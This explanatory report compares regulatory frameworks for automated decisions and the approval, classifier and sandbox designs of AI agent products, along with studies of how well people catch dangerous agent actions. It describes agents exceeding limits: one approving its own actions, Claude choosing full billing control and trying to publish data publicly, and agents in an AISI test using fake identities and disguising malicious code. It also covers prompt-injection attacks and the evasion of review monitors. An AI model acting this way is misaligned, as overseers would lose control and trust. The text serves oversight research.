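The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) is a questionnaire that departments must complete at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they must publish the final results. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions include effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The department's percentage of the maximum score determines which of four levels applies.

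The table below gives the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since revised the directive, but according to the 2026 guidance to the questionnaire, peer review and human involvement still vary across the same four levels.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Notice to the public | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
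|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Notice plus published documentation | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
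| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Notice plus published documentation | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

At levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Human involvement in individual decisions increases only once, between levels II and III. Level IV mostly adds outside scrutiny, much as aviation software held to the strictest standard needs more independent verification. Staff at that level must also take recurring training, and the department must be able to verify that they completed it.

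The boundary between levels II and III is therefore the most important one, but the scoring can put a system in level II when it belongs in level III. A system with the maximum score for impact and for type of decision, and zero for everything else, gets 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That puts it in level II, where it may decide alone. A real system would score some points on the other questions, but it would need about 26 from them to reach level III. A system that uses little sensitive data and a simple algorithm might not get that many, even if it has grave effects on people. AURA's averages have the same weakness.

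Another problem is the discount for safeguards. The questionnaire has 41 mitigation questions, worth 77 points, which cover topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score. A system with a raw score of 56% would drop to just under 48%, which moves it from level III to level II. The discount can therefore remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, though good consultation and clean data may well justify some credit. This again mixes up inherent and remaining risk, but the damage is limited because the discount can only change the level of a system fairly close to a boundary. Safeguards that a department adds later don't change the level until it completes a new assessment.

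The instructions for missing information are harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is told to choose the option with the lowest score. For risk questions, this treats an unknown risk as a low one. Not knowing whether a decision is reversible is a reason for more caution, as in IMDA's default refusal for actions without a policy.

The level also applies to the whole system. A benefits system that renews simple claims and cuts off disputed ones has a single level, even though a mistaken renewal costs the government a little money and a mistaken cut-off may leave someone unable to pay rent. A department could put the two tasks in separate systems, which would let it automate renewals while people still decide cut-offs.

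Outsiders can read and challenge a department's published answers, which partly makes up for these flaws. Singapore's framework has no comparable public record of each company's assessment.

### Automated decisions under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

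Article 22 sets a single threshold for how significant a decision must be, and doesn't require more careful review as the harm increases beyond it. It also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on everything the software recommends.

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch authority says reviewers must consider all relevant factors and not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. These are good tests of whether a reviewer could change the outcome, but they don't establish how often reviewers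 catch mistakes.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority enforced the rule against Uber, fining it €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR and that Uber said it would appeal.

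The dispute is partly about consequences. Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for instance when its systems concluded that they had taken detours to inflate fares. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. The Dutch authority said that computers had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. Uber can restore a suspended account in seconds, but a driver who was suspended for a week still loses that week's earnings.

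The case also shows the limits of enforcing such a rule after the fact. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and the French complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, dates from 2020. Article 22 doesn't put an approval gate in the software, so until a regulator intervenes, whether a decision goes to a person depends on how the company interprets the law.

EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) described as a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the first compromise draft among member states dropped that change. Member states agreed their overall position on 21 October 2026, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article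 22 applies until that process finishes.

New provisions replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The law firm FSP says organisations can now automate decisions in a wider range of circumstances. Ministers can also use secondary legislation to elaborate on what counts as "meaningful human involvement" and a "similarly significant" effect, so they could change how much oversight companies need without passing a new act. The UK regulator's guidance on the new provisions was still in draft when the privacy group EPIC (2026) commented on it in June.

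### Comparing the frameworks

| Framework | What is assessed | Who assesses it | What oversight follows | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | The agent's use, then its actions | The organisation deploying it; users can add limits | Approval at four kinds of checkpoint, refusal by default | No |
| Canada's directive | A whole decision system | The department, which publishes the result | Expert review, notice, a human final decision and senior approval, depending on level | Yes, for about 97 federal institutions |
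| GDPR Article 22 | The effect of a decision on a person | The organisation, subject to regulators and courts | No solely automated decision unless an exception applies | Yes |
| UK replacement for Article 22 | The effect of a decision on a person | The organisation, subject to the regulator and courts | Wider use of automated decisions, with safeguards | Yes |

In every row, the organisation that wants to automate makes the first assessment. This is hard to avoid because the organisation knows the most about the system, but it also has a reason to score itself leniently. Canada's publication requirement and the threat of a GDPR fine both discourage leniency. IMDA's framework relies on the company's own interest in avoiding mistakes, which is strong when the company would bear the loss and weaker when someone else would.

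The frameworks also differ in whose losses they cover. IMDA's checkpoints would stop the accounts-payable agent before it paid a new supplier €40,000 or deleted the supplier records. Article 22 would normally apply to neither action, because paying a company or deleting its records isn't a decision about a person, however much money is at stake. Canada's directive would probably not cover the deletion either, even if the agent worked for a federal department.

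If a company's AI agent withholds payment from a freelance translator it suspects of fraud, the company loses nothing and can release the money at any time, but the translator may miss a month's rent. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to that decision, yet a company that measured consequences only by its own losses would let the agent make it alone.

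## How do agent products decide when to ask?

An agent product has to decide on every action while the agent is running, whereas a written policy can leave hard cases to the staff who apply it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-step sequence in which the software blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, allows anything on a list of safe ones, and passes the rest to a person. Products differ in how they draw up the lists, and some now pass the rest to another AI model instead of a person.

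To compare how several products handle the same action, suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of supplier records. The folder has no backup, and the user never mentioned it.

### Permissions by type of tool

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, decides when to ask mainly by the type of tool. IMDA described its defaults in May 2026. The agent can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. It also needs approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but that approval is permanent for the project or command. Network requests need approval too. For other external tools, rules determine whether the agent can proceed, must ask or is blocked.

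Deleting the supplier folder requires a shell command, so the engineer would normally see an approval request. But the request might not appear if the engineer had permanently approved the same deletion command earlier, while clearing out temporary files.

These durations seem backwards, because approval for file edits expires and approval for shell commands doesn't, even though a shell command can do anything a file edit can and much more. Permanent approval is fairly safe for a narrow command, such as one that runs a particular set of tests, but much riskier for a command whose damage depends on the folder it acts on.

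Tencent's CodeBuddy adds two safeguards. It explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, so an engineer can learn that a cryptic command will copy a database and leave the original unchanged. It also monitors for injected commands and can require fresh approval for something the engineer has already allowed, for example if a later version of an approved command that downloads documentation also writes an unexpected file.

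Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for prototypes and stricter ones for projects that involve secrets or live systems. Consequences therefore influence when the agent asks mostly through someone's judgment of the whole project, made before the agent has proposed any action.

### A model that judges each action

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, decides whether to ask about each action separately. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. The user has to approve file uploads, which are always irreversible. A click might be irreversible, so a language model examines each proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

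If the supplier records were in a web-based accounting system, deleting them would take one click. The model would have to recognise that this click was different from the harmless ones before it. Relying on the model to do this is reasonable, since an agent's clicks all look alike, but it works only if the model understands the page.

The researchers tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None succeeded against the default configuration. When the researchers switched off the protections, planted instructions got the agent to leak private security keys and search email for one-time login codes. In one case the agent logged into its own control page and approved its own actions, which made the approval requirement useless.

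The test doesn't show how much the model's judgment contributed. The default configuration also isolated the agent from the rest of the computer, gave it a browser with no saved logins, and required approval for its plans. Any of these could have stopped an attack.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the cart, while four wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Two preferred the agent to ask more often than strictly necessary. This is a tiny sample, but the complaint about the cart seems right, since users can easily remove an item.

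### How users avoid prompts

Approval requests protect only the users who leave them on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

Many of these rules were very broad, though narrower ones could be sensible. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. A Python program can delete the supplier folder as easily as a shell command can, so a user with that rule might never see the request. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of all users with very broad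 rules could be 48% or about 24%.

A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to interpret because it combines users who turned off nearly every check with users who may have made a single exception for convenience. Bypassing checks can also be reasonable in an isolated environment that the user can throw away, which is the only place Anthropic recommends it.

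Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most prompts, but OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". It also describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with checks turned off.

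### An automated check in place of most prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview of an alternative in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions in the user's place. The classifier initially targeted mass deletion, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code.

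On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow from the last week of the month. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

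Each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user or organisation has set to allow the action, deny it or ask about it. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. It allows reading and ordinary file edits in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach or ask the user.

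The supplier deletion should fail at the third step, because the default list of blocked actions includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift the block by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who says "you can force-push" hasn't permitted Claude to overwrite a software project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch.

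The list is long and includes sending sensitive data outside the organisation, releasing software to live systems, granting access permissions, merging code that no human has approved, and disabling tests that protect security. Whether an action is on the list also depends on who made the thing at risk. Claude may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but not a database it came across, unless the user names it.

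Data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they should not go, is the one category of action the classifier is never supposed to approve. To do it, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other actions that the classifier should never approve, and can also tell it which internal repositories and domains to trust.

#### What the classifier receives

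When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the project's instruction file and Claude's earlier actions, except read-only ones. It leaves out the results of those actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, so an attacker can't persuade the classifier directly by planting text on a web page. A separate scanner checks incoming content for attempts to hijack Claude.

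This protection can also keep relevant information from the classifier. If Claude had read a note that the supplier folder had no backup, the classifier would not receive the note. Anthropic has fixed one version of this problem. Claude Code checks for unsaved code changes before running a command that could discard them, and gives the result to the classifier.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

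#### When the classifier keeps saying no

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, much as IMDA recommends when approval systems fail.

Users cannot change either threshold, and neither depends on how serious the blocked actions are. Three blocked attempts to delete temporary files count the same as three blocked attempts to expose a password. In an automated script with no user to ask, the fallback does nothing. The blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

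Anthropic reports that auto mode stops far more dangerous commands than people do, and gives three examples from inside the company. When uploading a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. When someone asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

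In at least the first and third cases, the user's request was harmless and the danger came from how Claude tried to carry it out. A check on the original request would have missed it. Anthropic picked these examples, so they don't show how often this happens or how many other cases got through.

Some customers add their own stricter rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block commands that delete whole folders. That rule would stop the supplier deletion before it reached the classifier. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks every action by hand. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, but in auto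 mode the user usually has to remember to arrange it.

### A restricted environment with a guarded exit

OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, but needs approval for actions outside it. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually change only the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

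In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional mode in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer looks for actions that leak data, search for passwords, weaken security or could cause irreversible damage. It may still approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

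If the supplier records are outside the project folder, Codex has to ask before deleting them, and the reviewer should refuse because the user never mentioned them. If they are inside, Codex can delete them without review, at least under the rules OpenAI describes. Huang and Zhou argue that the sandbox makes highly automated operation possible because it limits the damage. It does limit damage to the rest of the computer, but it treats replaceable and irreplaceable files inside it the same way. A company that uses this design should keep anything irreplaceable out of the folders the agent can change.

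The advantage is that few actions need review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. In manual mode, the user would have received all 720 requests.

Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. It sees the results of relevant actions and can occasionally look things up, so it might discover that the supplier folder has no backup. But seeing those results also exposes it to any malicious text in them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving commands. They add that the reviewer offers little protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, since such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do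 the damage inside the sandbox.

After a refusal, Codex is instructed not to seek the same result in another way. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### Who can change the settings

| Product | Default | What counts as consequential | Who can change it |
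|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBuddy | Ask before edits, commands and network requests (May 2026) | The type of tool | Users or organisations, for each project |
| Magentic-UI | Ask before actions that look irreversible or harmful (July 2025) | A developer's label, then a model's judgment | Users can require approval for everything or list permitted websites |
| Claude Code | Auto mode (since August 2026) | Destructive or irreversible actions, and effects outside the trusted environment | Users can switch modes at any time; administrators can disable auto mode |
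| Codex | Sandbox, with a person approving exits (April 2026) | Leaving the sandbox | Users can choose Auto-review or full access and edit the review policy; company policy takes precedence |

In all four products, users have considerable control over the checks on their own agents. This is reasonable for a personal project, where a mistake mostly harms the user. It is less appropriate when an employee's agent can delete the company's supplier records, so companies need settings that employees cannot override.

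Claude Code also prevents settings files inside a project from turning on auto mode or the mode that bypasses checks. Otherwise, someone could download a project and unknowingly get weaker oversight with it.

### Agents that shop and send email

Consumer agents also have to decide when to ask, and their users may never have written a permission rule. OpenAI and Meta both treat a purchase as consequential regardless of its price.

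On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working in the background. They can pay through a digital wallet that OpenAI introduced on 13 November, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase gets a security check and that the agent never receives the user's actual card details. The user reviews the items and total, chooses a card, and confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

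Meta's agent, Muse, also needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports this based on Meta's announcement of 24 November.

A rule that the agent must ask before every purchase is easy to understand, and it takes little time for someone who buys a few things a week. It would be a nuisance with the accounts-payable agent, which made 704 payments in a month. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and once they do, asking only about purchases above a set amount would probably work better.

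Approval rules for email are less uniform. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. It gives sending an email, purchases and deletions as examples of actions that may need extra review. But the most permissive setting may be available for an individual app, so ChatGPT could ask one user to approve every email and send another user's emails without asking. ChatGPT's prompts don't offer permanent approval in managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

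Users can set custom rules for OpenAI's dots, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of a dot that noticed a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaves password changes to the user and advises people to review "consequential work". That advice leaves users to decide which work is consequential.

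An approval rule for purchases can also miss other serious actions. In September 2026, a man used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise anyone was coming. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on approval he had already given. A purchase check wouldn't have helped because he was the seller. He could still have called off the sale, but the buyer would already have had his address.

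## Do people who are asked to approve catch dangerous actions?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests, and reviewers often approve them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The share of dangerous actions that people catch ranges across studies from about one in seven to about two in three.

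### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

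The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the same testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

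The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start, before they had much reason to be tired.

The 13.6% may not apply to everyone who uses an agent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the command deleted everything. A developer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual, which would make the real figure lower.

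The comparison with auto mode also leaves out false alarms. A check that refused every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the study. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that did better on it. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is far too large to be chance, and a difference in motivation would have to be very large to close it.

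### What happens in real sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are safe, so this high rate doesn't show that people are careless. If one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. The same people can evidently refuse an agent's proposal when they have a view on it. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% measures their engagement more than their ability to spot danger.

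Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

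This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems will do their most dangerous work in manual mode, so more serious accidents would happen there even if manual approval worked just as well.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose the safety systems flagged every seriously harmful session, but flagged one in 100 auto mode sessions overall and only one in 300 manual sessions. The rate of serious harm across all sessions would then be 2.4 per 10,000 in auto mode and 2.1 per 10,000 in manual mode, so auto mode would have no advantage. The real flagging rates may be very different, but the published percentages are compatible with this example. The grader was also a model, and its judgments of what the user had wanted could be wrong.

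Auto mode also misses some dangerous actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Anthropic never saw. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in normal work.

The study measured a human catch rate of 13.6% when people clicked through dozens of prompts in the middle of a project. It did not test how well people review one important change with their full attention. If that is a different task, Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes themselves makes sense despite the low catch rate.

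### People do better when they expect trouble

The claim that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game's developer analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands to access things outside the task, such as a file of passwords.

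Players did worst on a routine-looking command, which they approved 65% of the time. It ran a script with an ordinary name, but the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players also refused many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

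Academic studies have found figures in the same broad range. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which were malicious. The 20 who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the malicious requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven actions. Allowing the rest may not always have been a mistake. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which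 nobody had requested but seems fairly harmless.

| Setting | How common harmful or unrequested actions were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding session | One per session | 14% |
| Volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt | Half of requests | 45% |
| Simulated day of errands, approval for every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Browser game | About a third of commands | About two-thirds |

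These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. But in the three with higher catch rates, bad requests were common, and the game's players knew they were looking for threats. An office worker whose agent proposes one fraudulent payment a year is in a situation much more like the one in the first row.

An experiment with programmers suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the supplied tests missed, and participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are very small, and reviewing finished code isn't the same as approving an action, but the pattern is what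 we would expect from automation bias.

Participants usually didn't know they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

### A reviewer who refused

People sometimes stop an agent that nothing else has stopped. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a simulated hacking challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

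In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused to accept it.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its own staff were not approving the agents' actions. They discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

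This is one success, so it gives no catch rate. The maintainer was also better placed to catch a problem than most people who approve an agent's actions. The code came from strangers, not from an assistant the maintainer had chosen and seen succeed many times, and checking strangers' code is a large part of a maintainer's job. A developer who gets a permission prompt halfway through another task has neither advantage. The incident is therefore a good argument for keeping human review of code that many people will depend on, but it provides little evidence about whether people still read permission prompts after dozens in one day.

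Reviewers can also prevent harm without recognising it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised browser agents often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, and so avoided manipulative web pages they hadn't noticed. This caution also ends some tasks that would have gone fine.

### Fewer requests, and whole plans

The most common response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome. Its results come from modelling rather than from observing people, but they are consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

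Asking people less often doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model approved eight safe actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% among people who had to decide on all 18 actions. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the case for fewer prompts, but it does suggest that people also need other help to catch dangerous actions.

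Someone also has to decide which approval requests to remove. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

People can also approve a plan instead of each step. Plans are usually in plain language and describe things users care about, which may be why users reject so many of them. But a plan doesn't show how the agent will carry it out. A plan to "set up read-only billing access" would have looked fine in the case where Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

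*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when people checked the work of Microsoft's Magentic-UI. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Plan approval is therefore good for catching misunderstandings about the goal, but consequential steps still need their own check.

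### Evidence the agent didn't write

A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account can only catch mistakes that the account reveals. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, although the cart contained only two.

Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skip an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer interface on 12 people, participants found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one.

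Hossain and colleagues tried to solve this by getting the evidence from a separate monitor. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks safe to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

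Their monitor records the tools the agent actually uses and tracks which files came from which data. It never reads the agent's description of its work. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different amount of this information:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
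| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, however they were presented. Reviewers who were told the consequence did about eight percentage points better, after adjustment, than those who saw the same facts in a log, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to four points worse, so there may be no difference. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers in both groups approved seven of 30.

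Going from the first row to the last adds about 17 seconds of reading per request. For the accounts-payable agent, that would add about a minute and a half a month if people reviewed only its five risky actions, but more than nine hours if they reviewed all 2,005.

For the €40,000 payment, the company's software could show the approver the bank account on file for the supplier, when it last changed, and whether anyone had confirmed the change by phone. If an invoice listed a fraudster's account number, the approver could then see that it didn't match the one on file. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records, because an attacker who controlled the agent could change them to match the invoice.

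A good monitor can also block some actions itself. When Hossain and colleagues let theirs block actions automatically, the share of malicious runs in which one agent completed an unauthorised action fell from 43% to 5%, while the share of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 87% to 83%. They suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks enough evidence to decide. This seems a better use of people's time than confirming what software has already established, as long as the screen clearly shows what evidence is missing.

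### Auditing the reviewers

Companies usually know how many requests their staff approved but not how many dangerous ones the staff caught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure from reviewers' behaviour. The obvious measures take little effort to collect but are easy to misread.

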